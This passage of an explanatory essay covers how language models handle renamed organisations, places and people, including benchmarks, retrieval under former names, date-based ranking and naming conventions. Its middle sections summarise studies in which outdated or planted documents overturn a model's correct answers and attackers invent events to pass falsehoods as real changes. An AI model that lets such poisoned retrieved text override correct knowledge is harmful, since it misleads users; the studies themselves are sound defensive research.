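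| RecencyQA | Older question sets and a language model | Sometimes implied by the context | Class of expected change | How soon the answer changes | Not systematically |
| ViAdminShift | Official conversion table | None, or after the reform | New name, old name or both | Provinces and wards | Yes, mostly through mergers |

RecencyQA shows that a benchmark can easily fail to account for a name change. Piryani and colleagues use "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" as an example of a question whose answer changes rarely and at a steady rate, but Twitter was renamed X in 2023. The label describes how often the chief executive changes and doesn't indicate that the name in the question is outdated.

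A later version of DyKnow varies the subject's name. In *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2025) asked each question using three different names for its subject and counted how often all three produced the same answer. GPT-4 gave the same answer for 91% of facts, the instruction-trained Llama 3 for 76%, and Llama 3 without instruction training for 32%.

The list of names includes a few former ones, such as Royal Dutch Shell and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), but most are nicknames, abbreviations and translations, and the paper gives no separate result for former names. A few names refer to a different entity. The paper lists Mitsubishi Motors as another name for Mitsubishi Group, but it is a separate company with its own chief executive, so a model that gives different answers for the two may be right. A model that gives the same outdated answer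 under all three names also gets a perfect consistency score.

In the same paper, Mousavi and colleagues tried to make models more consistent by fine-tuning them on text in which every name for an athlete carried the same identifier. GPT-2's consistency rose from 28% to 38%, but OLMo 1B's fell from 13% to 8%. Replacing all the variants with one standard name raised OLMo's consistency to 33% and barely changed GPT-2's. The test covered only 28 athletes, so ten percentage points is about three athletes.

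There is very little evidence on renamed organisations. EvolveBench and DynaQuest show that models give outdated facts about subjects whose names stay the same. ViAdminShift shows that a model that has learned a new name can still use the old one, but it covers only places in one country, after one heavily reported reform.

### Right about the director, wrong about the merger

Suppose Ruth Adeyemi stayed on after the merger as the first director of Halden Orme. In December 2026, a user asks the example model who directs the Northgate Institute. The model, whose training data ends in June 2024, answers "Ruth Adeyemi". If the benchmark's record still lists Adeyemi with no end date, the benchmark marks this answer correct. The model also appears up to date, because it has learned that Adeyemi replaced Paul Venn.

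But the model got credit for its answer without having learned that the institute no longer exists. It could still answer that Halden Orme does not exist, or list Halden Orme and Northgate as two current laboratories.

A newer document would not necessarily help. "Ruth Adeyemi, director of Halden Orme, spoke on Tuesday" is enough to answer a question about the director of Halden Orme, but it does not mention Northgate or Orme Laboratory. Testing knowledge of the merger requires questions about which organisations combined and when. ViAdminShift has 34 questions of roughly this kind, such as which former provinces make up the present Ho Chi Minh City.

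### What these scores mean for a model that can search

Many of these scores are *closed-book*, meaning that the model answered without access to documents. Many current products can search the web, and closed-book scores are a poor guide to how accurately those products answer. In DynaQuest, an 8-billion-parameter model with retrieved pages scored more than four times as high as GPT-4o without them.

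A total score can also hide whether a model has knowledge of a change. On all of ViAdminShift's questions, seven small models with no knowledge of the reform got 32% to 35% right without documents, while five with that knowledge got 37% to 65%, so the two groups came within two points of each other. But on a subset of questions where the models received old and new passages together, the small models gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time and the others at most 5%. Knowledge of the reform may have helped the others choose the right passage, though they also differed from the small models in size or developer.

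Closed-book results still help predict what a model will say when it does not search. DynaQuest supplies the retrieved pages automatically, so it does not test whether a model would search for them. The decision to search may depend on the ability RecencyQA measures. A model that expects an institute's name never to change has little reason to check it, and even less if it is confident in an outdated answer about Northgate.

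The name that a model searches for also affects which pages it finds, as in the earlier Halden Centre example. None of these benchmarks measures that effect separately. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) comes closer to real use, because its questions are meant for models that search and are built from recent changes to Wikidata. Each question must have exactly one correct answer in a dated copy of the database. A researcher could adapt this method to renames by asking about the same organisation under its old and new names and comparing the searches as well as the answers.

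## How far does retrieval fix the problem?

Retrieval can supply facts that a model's training data lacks, such as the merger that created Halden Orme. But after the model decides to search, the search system still has to find the evidence, which may use any of the entity's names, and the model has to work out which of the retrieved documents apply to the question.

### Searching under every name

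Suppose a user asks in December 2026, "Who runs the Northgate Institute?" As in the earlier example, Ruth Adeyemi replaced Paul Venn as director in November 2023 and later became the first director of Halden Orme. A search for "Northgate Institute" alone would mostly return pages from 2015 to March 2024. Venn was director for more than eight of those years and Adeyemi for about four months, so the model would probably answer "Paul Venn", which is three years out of date. Even if it answered "Ruth Adeyemi", it would be describing an institute that no longer exists.

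With dated name records, a system can search in four steps:

1. Resolve the mention. An entity linker matches "Northgate Institute" to the identifier E1.
2. Fetch all the dated names. E1 has two, Northgate Institute and Halden Centre. The merger relation leads on to E3, Halden Orme.
3. Search under each name.
4. Restrict each name to the period in which it was valid.

| Search | Period | What the pages show |
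|---|---|---|
| "Northgate Institute" | 2015 to March 2024 | Venn is director, then Adeyemi from November 2023 |
| "Halden Centre" | March 2024 to January 2025 | Adeyemi is director |
| "Halden Orme" | From January 2025 | Adeyemi is director of the merged organisation |

The model can now answer that the Northgate Institute became part of Halden Orme, which Ruth Adeyemi runs. A system that fetched only E1's own names would have traced it only as far as January 2025. The model also has to treat Halden Orme as E1's successor, not as a third name for E1.

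Each step can fail. If no name record exists, the system has to build one from text. *Extraction of Evolution Descriptions from the Web* (2017) presents a program that takes a Wikipedia query or a web address, picks out passages that describe a name change, and arranges them in a timeline by the first year each one mentions. This works only if someone has written such a passage.

Searching under more names also brings in more unrelated pages. "Halden" on its own would mostly find the Norwegian town. To limit this, the program in *Effective Slot Filling Based on Shallow Distant Supervision Methods* (2014) keeps an extra name only if that name and the original are most often associated with the same Wikipedia page. This check would remove "Halden", but it could also remove a real name that the entity shares with something better known.

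The date restriction helps with reused names. A search for the history of the Cursor editor should not use "Grok Build" for pages from before 30 November 2026, because until then the name belonged to the terminal tool. But if the search for "Northgate Institute" strictly filtered pages by publication date, it would miss an April 2024 article that mentions "the Halden Centre, formerly the Northgate Institute", which may be the best evidence of the rename. It seems safer to use the period to rank pages than to exclude them.

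### What does searching under former names gain?

Adding names to a search is a form of *query expansion*, which researchers were studying for news archives well before chatbots. *Incorporating terminology evolution for query translation in text* (Bedathur, Weikum and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a query about Sri Lanka, which should also find documents that use the former name Ceylon.

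In the same year, Kanhabua and Nørvåg, in *Exploiting Time-based Synonyms in Searching Document Archives*, measured what dated names add to search. They collected names from 89 snapshots of Wikipedia, treating the text of each link as a name for the page it led to. The snapshot dates were a poor guide to when people used a name. "Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger", for example, was dated May 2005 to March 2009, a period that starts just after Ratzinger became pope. So they looked for bursts in the use of each name in twenty years of *The New York Times*. When they checked 500 of the new dates by hand, 51% were right for entities in general and 73% for people, companies and other organisations.

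They then ran 20 queries on a news archive, each with a date range, and three people judged the results.

| Relevant documents, on average | Original name only | With names from the period |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 10 results | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| In the first 20 results | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| In the first 30 results | 1.0 | 8.4 |

This is a large gain, but the researchers chose entities with more than 30 names each, most of them tied to a particular time. Some queries also used a name for a period before it was in use, such as "Pope Benedict XVI" for 1988 to 2005, so the original search was almost bound to fail. The added names include former company names (Kresge for Kmart, Telewest Communications for Virgin Media), but also job titles and nicknames such as "Senator Clinton" and "Slim Shady". The study doesn't report results for official renames separately, so the gain for a case like Northgate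 is unknown.

Expansion can also make a search worse if the system picks the wrong entity. In a second experiment, Kanhabua and Nørvåg added names that stay valid over time to a standard method that already expands queries with words from the top results. On 42 queries that exactly matched a Wikipedia title, this raised the share of relevant documents found from 69.4% to 74.1%. When they loosened the matching to cover 149 queries, it lowered the share from 67.6% to 59.3%. *Early Stage Sparse Retrieval with Entity Linking* (2022) reports gains from adding the names of linked entities to queries and passages, though it covers entity names in general rather than former names. The share of relevant passages that appeared in the first 1,000 results rose by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on four sets of queries, and by 2.7 to 4.9 points when these results were combined with those of an ordinary search.

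A later demonstration shows why strict date limits are risky. *QUEST*, by Kanhabua and Nørvåg, describes a search tool that suggests names for the chosen period. A query for "Kmart" from 1987 to 2000 becomes "Kmart OR Kresge". According to the paper, the company took the name Kmart in 1962. A filter based on that date would have dropped "Kresge", even though the paper's method had found the old name in use in 1987.

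The system also needs the list of names after the search, to recognise that a page about the Halden Centre concerns E1. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) handles this for Chinese companies mentioned in search results. Its program first looks for an exact match, then consults a table of aliases that includes former names from Wikidata, and compares spellings only if both fail.

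### Searching a registry

An official registry can make names less important because it attaches notices to a company's identifier. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) built a retrieval system that works this way, using seven million records from Switzerland's official commercial gazette, which publishes notices of new companies, management changes, liquidations and bankruptcies.

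Their program turns the records into a graph in which companies and people connect through dated events. A language model classifies each user's question, and the class determines which search tools are available. The model makes up to four rounds of lookups. If a lookup fails, the software returns a message that suggests how to recover, for instance by searching for a missing identifier. The model writes the answer in a final call, and the user can inspect the records behind it.

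On 60 questions, the system's average correctness score was 0.83, against 0.26 for the best system that searched plain passages. Names probably explain only part of this difference. The graph can also rank companies by capital or follow a chain of connections, which passage search does badly.

The graph's method for matching names would not connect a renamed company's two names. It puts a name in lower case, sorts the words alphabetically and joins them, so "Doe, John" and "John Doe" both become "doejohn". But "Northgate Institute" becomes "institutenorthgate" and "Halden Centre" becomes "centrehalden". The graph would have to connect them through the company's official number, which it also stores, provided the number stays the same through the rename. The records start in September 2018, so gazette notices of earlier name changes would be missing.

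### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

A wider search finds more outdated pages as well as more current ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested what happens when a model that already knows the current answer receives an outdated document. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each case they wrote a question, a current answer, an outdated answer and a short document supporting each answer.

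An answer counts as poisoned if the model was right without any document and wrong after receiving the outdated one. Qwen2.5 7B answered 51 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but got 39 of those (76%) wrong after receiving an outdated document.

That figure comes from a prompt that called the document "most current" and told the model to follow it over its own knowledge, so it partly reflects models following instructions. With a neutral heading and no instruction, the rate on medical questions was 37% for Qwen2.5 7B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all four subjects, the neutral rates for these two small models ranged from 15% to 44%. With the strong instruction, the rates for four open models of up to 72 billion parameters ranged from 17% for software to 91% for medicine, and larger models were not consistently safer.

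Outdated documents also misled more capable models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect was weaker in the other subjects, where it overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

The documents were one-line recommendations, without the clues a real page might contain, such as a notice that it is no longer maintained. The study also covers changed guidance rather than changed names. Still, an old page about Northgate seems likely to cause the same kind of error. A model that had learned of Adeyemi's appointment could go back to naming Venn after reading it.

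When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date medical document instead, the models corrected at least 97% of their wrong answers and kept all their right ones. The difficulty is telling up-to-date documents from outdated ones.

### Stating when a document stops applying

Putting a date on each document would seem the obvious remedy. To test it, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 changes with a clear end date for the old rule and showed each model the same old document twice, once with a question date when the rule still held and once with a later one. They then compared how often the model gave the old answer:

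gap = share of old answers while the rule held − share of old answers after it had ended

The gap would be 1 for a model that always switched at the right time and 0 for one that ignored the dates.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
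| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only document dates, the large models switched correctly in six or seven of the 50 cases. When it stated when the old rule ended, they almost always switched. The dates-only test is somewhat unfair, because a document's date doesn't show when its content stopped being true, but most web pages don't show this either.

The result supports giving a model the dated name record, such as "The name Northgate Institute was valid until March 2024", because the large models made good use of explicit end dates like this one. This record wouldn't show when a director left, so the record for the post of director would need its own end date.

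Warning a model that a document may be out of date is probably not enough. When a separate prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the documents, it labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. With an instruction to follow the document, it then gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without one.

### Ranking documents by date

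A search system can also try to put current documents first, so that the model never reads the old ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a fixed formula on sets of one current and two outdated documents:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says that it replaces something

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose the collection runs from 2015 to 2026, and the user asks who runs the Northgate Institute. A 2018 page about Northgate closely matches the question, with a similarity of 0.9, and scores 0.45 + 0.14 = 0.59. A 2026 page about Halden Orme matches less well, at 0.6, but scores 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 and comes first. If a directory republishes the 2018 page with a 2026 date, however, the old page scores 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 and wins. (The similarity values are invented.)

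The experiment showed the same dependence on dates. With accurate dates, the formula reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions, but rates remained between 53% and 61%. Without dates, its effect ranged from a 4.0-point reduction to a 1.1-point increase. With wrong dates, the system never selected the current document, which made it worse than a search that ignored dates. In an earlier, more idealised test, a rule that favoured recent documents had eliminated poisoning, so the method can work well when every date is right.

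### The date on which a page was fetched

Web pages often come with several dates, and some are almost irrelevant to whether the content is current. A *collection date* records when a program fetched a copy of a page, so old content can have a recent collection date. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models account for this.

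They took questions from DynaQuest, the benchmark built from changes in Wikipedia's infoboxes, and gave each model an older and a newer version of the same page, with the time of the last edit to each. They then swapped the two collection dates and left everything else alone. One question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, as of 16 July 2025:

| | Older version | Newer version |
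|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Last edited | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collected, first arrangement | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collected, second arrangement | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The right answer is the Bruins in both arrangements. But on 595 pages, moving the question's date from the newer version to the older one reduced five open-weight models' exact-match accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. When the models lost the right answer, they mostly gave the outdated one instead. On 128 other pages, accuracy fell by 38.3 to 53.1 points.

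Oh and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations:

- Models might have read the later collection date as a sign of a different source. But telling them that both texts were archived versions of the same page left losses of 42.2 to 57.8 points.
- They might not have known that the date was unimportant. An instruction not to choose by collection date left losses of 37.9 to 50.8 points.
- They might have preferred whichever version was collected first. But when the other date was the day before the question's date, so that the matching version was the later one, accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points.
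- They might have been recalling old facts from training. But on invented facts the losses were even larger, at 92.2 to 95.7 points.

The models seem to treat a collection date on or near the date in the question as a sign that the text applies to that date. When both collection dates were months after the question's date, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points.

Turning reasoning on cut Qwen3.5 35B's loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But reasoning does not reliably fix the problem, because Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons, still lost 51.8 points. Two leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. Claude lost 14.1 points on invented facts at a low reasoning setting, but mostly because its answers were longer than the reference answers, and nearly all of its answers contained the current fact.

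This result is compatible with GPT-5.5's poor results on outdated medical documents because the tasks differ. Oh and colleagues supplied both versions with their edit times, so the model only had to choose between them. In the medical test, the model saw only the outdated document and had to rely on its own knowledge to reject it. A model that searches only for the old name is in much the same position.

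The researchers assigned the collection dates themselves, so the losses don't show how often live systems go wrong. A smaller test used the real collection date, which was the same for both versions. Showing that date lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points, although the difference was statistically clear for only three of the five models. Developers can therefore reasonably leave collection dates out of the prompt unless the user asks about them.

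### Why "newest wins" is the wrong rule

Suppose a system had perfect dates and always chose the newest document. It would still fail in at least three situations.

The newest page can give the wrong answer to a question about the past. If a user asks who ran the Northgate Institute in 2019, the newest page names Ruth Adeyemi, but the answer is Paul Venn. A better rule is to choose the latest version that existed on the date in question. When Oh and colleagues had a program apply this rule before the model read anything, accuracy on questions about the earlier date was 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than when the model received both versions without collection dates. However, the rule also discards later corrections, and a history of the institute from 2025 could be the most accurate source on 2019.

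Announcements cause a different error. Suppose an article from May 2024 reports that the Halden Centre will merge with Orme Laboratory in January 2025. In September 2024, this may still be the newest document, even though the centre is independent. If the merger later falls through, there may be no newer page that corrects the report. Cursor's rename had a similar but shorter gap, because "@Build" was to replace "@Cursor" a week after the name changed. The system needs the date the change is due to take effect and evidence of whether it happened.

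Finally, new pages repeat old names. Directories copy old entries, and journalists use the name they know. An article from 2026 about "the Northgate Institute" doesn't show that the institute went back to its old name. But the article may be accurate about everything else, so discarding it would be a mistake.

A model also can't rely on whether a document seems to answer the question. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 568 invented company facts, each with one current document among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The outdated documents use the present tense and aren't labelled as old. The paper's method scores each document by combining the model's judgement of whether it contains enough information to answer with the model's confidence in each next word, then favours the documents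 that score highest. It achieved the best result in 28 of 30 comparisons with other methods. For a renamed entity, though, the model's judgement of whether a document contains enough information could favour an outdated one. A 2018 page about Northgate's director seems to answer "Who runs the Northgate Institute?" completely, while a current page about Halden Orme may not mention Northgate at all.

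### Keeping versions and changes in order

Some systems store the relationship between an old document and its replacement instead of relying on dates alone. VersionRAG, which Daniel Huwiler, Kurt Stockinger and Jonathan Fürst introduced in 2025, arranges documents in a graph of versions and sends each question to the version it concerns. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) reports that VersionRAG reached 90% accuracy on questions about versioned technical documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

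This should work well for a software manual, where every edition clearly belongs to the same series. A rename is harder because it often breaks the series. If the Halden Centre set up a new website and let Northgate's lapse, the page addresses would not show that the new pages replaced the old ones. The system would need a name record to connect them.

Xu proposes attaching a period of validity to each stored passage. Outside that period, the time-based part of the passage's score falls almost to zero. The system also scores the reliability of sources and the links between passages. On an invented set of company policies, it ranked the right passage first 62.0% of the time, against 31.0% for a search on similarity alone, and stale answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%. But inside the validity period, the time score still halves every 30 days by default. That seems wrong for names and founding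 dates, which can stay correct for decades, and it brings back some of the bias towards new documents that the validity period should remove.

EvoTrustRAG looks for an explanation of why documents disagree. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrustRAG*, start from the observation that two conflicting values may reflect a real change, a planted falsehood, or evidence too weak to tell. Their system works as follows:

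1. A language model extracts each fact as an entity, a property and a value, with the exact words that support it.
2. The system groups facts that give different values for the same property of the same entity.
3. For each pair, it scores the possible explanations and accepts the best one only if it scores at least 0.75 and leads the next by at least 0.25. Otherwise the conflict stays unresolved.
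4. It removes explanations that contradict one another within a group.
5. It passes the result to the model that writes the answer. After a real change, both values stay, and the question determines which comes first. The system sets aside a suspected falsehood and marks an unresolved conflict as such.

The score for a real change multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1:

change score = strength of the evidence for the order × strength of the link to a specific event

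Suppose one page names Venn as Northgate's director and another names Adeyemi. If their dates clearly put Venn first (1.0), but no text reports a handover (0.25), the score is 0.25 and the system will not accept a change. If an article states that Adeyemi succeeded Venn in November 2023, both numbers can be 1.0 and the system can accept the change. The requirement for a specific event separates this method from "newest wins". When the researchers removed the evidence about events, the share of real changes the system recognised fell from 83.4% to 64.8%.

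| Questions about | Ordinary retrieval | Best other method | EvoTrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current value | 70.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| A past value | 48.2% | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| The change itself | 42.0% | 69.7% | 76.8% |

EvoTrustRAG's gain is on past values and changes, where ordinary retrieval is weakest, but it answered only 82.7% of the questions, fewer than any other method in the comparison. The researchers constructed most of the conflicts themselves and put a clear event behind each real change. Ordinary web pages will often describe changes less clearly. An attacker can also exploit the system's need for such an event by inventing one. Under the strongest attack, the system classified 16.0% of planted falsehoods as real changes, about half the rate of the next-best method.

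Nie and colleagues did not test renames or mergers, but their system's design suggests two weaknesses. The system labels each fact as past, current, in transition or unknown. It has no label for "planned", so it might treat a detailed announcement of a merger as a completed merger. It also compares only facts about the same entity. If one page names Venn as director of the Northgate Institute and another names Adeyemi as director of the Halden Centre, the system will not detect a conflict unless an entity linker has already matched both names to E1. With Halden Orme, even a perfect linker would keep the two entities separate, and only a record or document that reports the merger would connect Northgate's last director to the person now in charge.

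## Which name should the model use?

Once a model has linked an entity's names, it still has to choose which one to write. Newspapers, encyclopedias and archives have long faced the same choice, and most of their rules favour one of four names: the current official name, the name in use at the time being discussed, the name most readers know, or the name the user chose.

### Four candidate rules

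The current official name is the safest choice for anything with practical consequences, such as a contract, an invoice or a parcel label. A model that can search can also check that name against a register. But using the current name for past events produces false statements. "Halden Orme published a salmonella survey in 2018" can't be right, because Halden Orme didn't exist until 2025.

Historians usually prefer the name an entity had at the time, which matches the documents a reader will find and avoids misdating. That name is less useful to someone who doesn't know what became of the entity. For example, a reader who learns that the Northgate Institute surveyed salmonella in 2018 and wants the raw data needs to know to ask Halden Orme now.

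Using the name most readers know makes a short answer easy to understand, and many people still say "Twitter". But a model has to infer what readers know from its training data. The example model's data contains far more text about Northgate than about the Halden Centre, so under this rule it would keep using the old name long after readers had switched to the new one. The rule could also reinforce itself if chatbots keep writing the old name and developers train later models on their output.

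Repeating the user's own term keeps a conversation easy to follow and avoids an unrequested correction. It fails when the term refers to something else, as "Grok Build" did until the Cursor editor also took that name. It also fails when someone other than the user will read the result. A job applicant who asks in December 2026 for a cover letter to "the Northgate Institute" would want the letter to use the institute's current name.

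### The rules applied to Northgate

These rules conflict less than they seem to, because the present is also a time under discussion. Using the name of the period gives a good answer to all three requests below, as long as the model knows about the changes and links the names where the reader needs it. (The report and its finding are invented.)

| Request in December 2026 | A good answer |
|---|---|
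| Does the Northgate Institute still test food? | No. It became the Halden Centre in 2024 and merged into Halden Orme in 2025. Halden Orme now tests drugs. |
| Who ran the Halden Centre in 2019? | Paul Venn. Its name at the time was the Northgate Institute. |
| What did the 2018 report conclude? Please quote it. | "The Northgate Institute found salmonella in 4% of samples." (The institute is now part of Halden Orme.) |

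The quotation keeps the old name because that is the report's wording. Any explanation belongs outside the quotation marks, or in square brackets if it has to go inside. A citation should also keep the old name, with Northgate as the publisher, so that a librarian can find the report.

A phrase such as "the Halden Centre, formerly the Northgate Institute" combines two of the rules by giving both the newer name and the familiar one. It suits the first mention in an answer, especially if the user started from the old name. But the wording has to fit the kind of change. "Halden Orme, formerly the Northgate Institute" would present a merger as a rename and leave out Orme Laboratory. "Halden Orme, which the Halden Centre and Orme Laboratory formed in 2025" is longer but correct.

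After the first mention, the second name is usually unnecessary. So is an old name that has been out of use for so long that nobody would search for it. IBM was called the Computing-Tabulating-Recording Company until 1924, but a user who asks about its share price doesn't need to know that. For a city like Plovdiv, which has changed names eleven times, an answer should include only the names relevant to the question.

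### What Wikipedia and the Associated Press do

Under Wikipedia's policy on article titles, editors should give extra weight to independent, reliable English-language sources written after a name change. If those sources routinely use the new name, the title should change, and if they keep using the old one, it should stay. This is a version of "the name most readers know", but it removes the old name's advantage from years of earlier text. A model can't easily apply the policy from memory, because so much of its training text is undated. A system with retrieval could, by looking only at sources from after the change. If it finds just two or three independent sources, as it might for a regional laboratory, the official name would be the better guide.

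The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, has put more weight on who has the authority to make a change and who will read the result. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and Denali, North America's highest mountain, "Mount McKinley". The AP kept "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging the new name, because other countries don't have to accept the change and the agency has readers all over the world. It adopted "Mount McKinley" because the mountain is entirely within the United States and the president had the authority to rename it.

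The AP and Wikipedia can adopt the same name at different times. Ukraine adopted "Kyiv" as the official English spelling of its capital in 1995. The AP switched from "Kiev" in August 2019 and Wikipedia in September 2020. Although this was a change of spelling rather than a rename, a model that followed the AP in early 2020 would have written "Kyiv", while one that followed Wikipedia would have written "Kiev".

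Google Maps shows "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. A chatbot could choose names by location too, but it would often have to guess where the user is, and two people who compared answers might reasonably wonder why they differed.

### The Department of Defense and the "Department of War"

Since September 2025, the US Department of Defense has used a name for itself that differs from its legal name. *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that Trump signed on September 5, permits the department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title in letters, public statements and ceremonies, and in non-statutory executive-branch documents. Where a statute refers to the Department of Defense, that name controls until the law changes.

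A model could easily learn from the Department of Defense's own announcement, wrongly, that the department's old name had been replaced. The headline is *Trump Renames DOD to Department of War*, but the first sentence describes the new name as "a secondary title".

Only Congress can change the legal name, and it passed up one chance to do so in 2025. The final version of that year's defence authorisation bill left the name alone, according to AlterNet's *House defense bill ignores Trump’s 'Department of War' name change*, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump signed the bill on 18 December. In 2026 supporters tried again:

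- In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included the rename in its version of the next bill, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Senate committee backs Department of War name change*.
- On 22 July the House passed its own version, also with the rename, by 216 votes to 212. Freking (2026), in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*, noted that a final bill might not be ready until after the November elections.
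- On 26 October the rename was still not law, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*.
- A draft spending bill dated 15 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), uses the existing name throughout its opening pages.

On this evidence the legal name in early December 2026 is still the Department of Defense. A final bill could change that within weeks, so a model that can search should check before it answers.

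The executive order justifies the name "Department of War" by citing the 1789 law, signed by George Washington, that created a department of that name, and by arguing that the name conveys a readiness to fight and win wars as well as to defend. EconoTimes reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote in October that "words define the mission, and the mission drives everything else". A more practical argument is that the department now uses the name for itself, as in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official news item that refers to the "War Department" and the "Secretary of War". People generally let an organisation choose its own name, and a user who has just read such an item will probably use that name in a question.

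In Jurist's *Only Congress Can Rename a Cabinet Department. The Senate Should Say No* (2026), the former international prosecutor David M. Crane objects to both the method of renaming the department and the new name. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee argued that the change was unnecessary, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Cost is another concern. EconoTimes reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $10 million for a limited change and up to $125 million for a broad and rapid one, and possibly hundreds of millions if Congress puts the name into law. A writer who keeps "Department of Defense" can also argue that it is the name in statutes and the one most readers abroad will recognise. Freking's AP report still called Pete Hegseth the "Defense Secretary" in July 2026.

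The department's new name previously belonged to a different organisation. As EconoTimes explains, the War Department of 1789 became the Department of the Army in 1947. The present department grew out of a separate body, the National Military Establishment, which became the Department of Defense in 1949. "Department of War" therefore refers to one organisation in a document from 1943 and to a larger one in a press release from 2026. A model that treats the two as one could give the old War Department's wartime staff numbers as part of the present department's history.

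NOTUS reported in *House Panel Backs ‘Department of War’ Rename in $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill* that a House committee split along party lines over the rename, so some readers will take either name on its own as a political statement. A reasonable first mention is "the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War". Putting the legal name first is also a choice, but anyone can check which name is legal, and the two names would switch places if Congress passed the rename. After that, the model can use the user's term or "the Pentagon". It has no reason to correct a user who writes "Department of War", because the executive order allows that title. If the user asks whether the name has legally changed, or wants help with a contract, the model should give the legal position and its date.

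Tests of which disputed name chatbots choose are hard to find, but *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2024), by Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch, comes fairly close. The researchers asked language models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it, and found that the answer often depended on the language. The study concerns ownership, but the choice of name could well depend on language too, with a question in Spanish more likely to produce "Gulf of Mexico" than one in English. A model that writes "Department of Defense" may also seem biased when it is only repeating the most common name in its training text, much as models that had learned Vietnam's new provinces still gave the old ones by default.

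### People who have changed their names

People change their names when they marry or divorce, convert to a religion, move to another country, escape an abusive partner or transition to another gender. The phrase "now X, formerly Y" helps readers when X is a laboratory, but when X is a transgender person it may reveal that they are transgender, which they may have told only a few people. Using a transgender person's former name without consent is called *deadnaming*. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) lists both deadnaming and outing among the harms that AI systems have caused.

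A model should usually use a person's current name, even when describing the past. "Maya Lindqvist joined the Northgate Institute in 2016" is fine even if Lindqvist (who is invented) had a different name that year, because the person is the same and the sentence implies nothing false.

A former name has legitimate uses. It may be the only name on a degree certificate, a patent, a court judgment or a sporting record, and someone verifying the record needs to match it to the current name. Lindqvist might supply both names and ask for help assembling a publication list. An employer might need to confirm, with Lindqvist's permission, a degree from before the change. In both cases, someone needs to find a specific record and Lindqvist has agreed to the names being connected. A colleague who asks "What was Maya's old name?" has no specific record to find and no such agreement, so the model should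 decline to help.

Public figures are different because readers may know them mainly by the earlier name. Wikipedia's style manual allows a living transgender person's former name in the opening of their biography only if the person was already notable under it. Otherwise, editors should leave it out of the biography, even when reliable sources have printed it. The AP's guidance similarly limits former names to cases where readers need them to understand the news or where the person asks for them. Under either rule, a model could explain that a famous athlete won a medal under another name, but should not volunteer the former name of a little-known food scientist.

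A model can reasonably search for an institute under every name it has had, but doing the same for a private person may connect two sets of records that the person has deliberately kept apart. Even if the answer leaves out the former name, the search query can send both names to another company. A cautious system would search for a private person only under the name in the question, and add other names only if that person supplied them or clearly agreed to their use.

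A transgender researcher who lists early papers on a CV may be outed by the former name on them. Theresa Jean Tanenbaum, a researcher who campaigned for change, argued in *Nature* in 2020 that publishers should let transgender scholars correct their names on past papers. Many publishers now do so, often without a public correction notice, because the notice would reveal the change. But a publisher can correct only its own copies. The old name may remain in other papers' reference lists, search indexes and downloaded files, and it will remain in the training data of any model trained before the correction. A model with retrieval should therefore use the name on the publisher's current page, even if a different one appears far more often in its training data.

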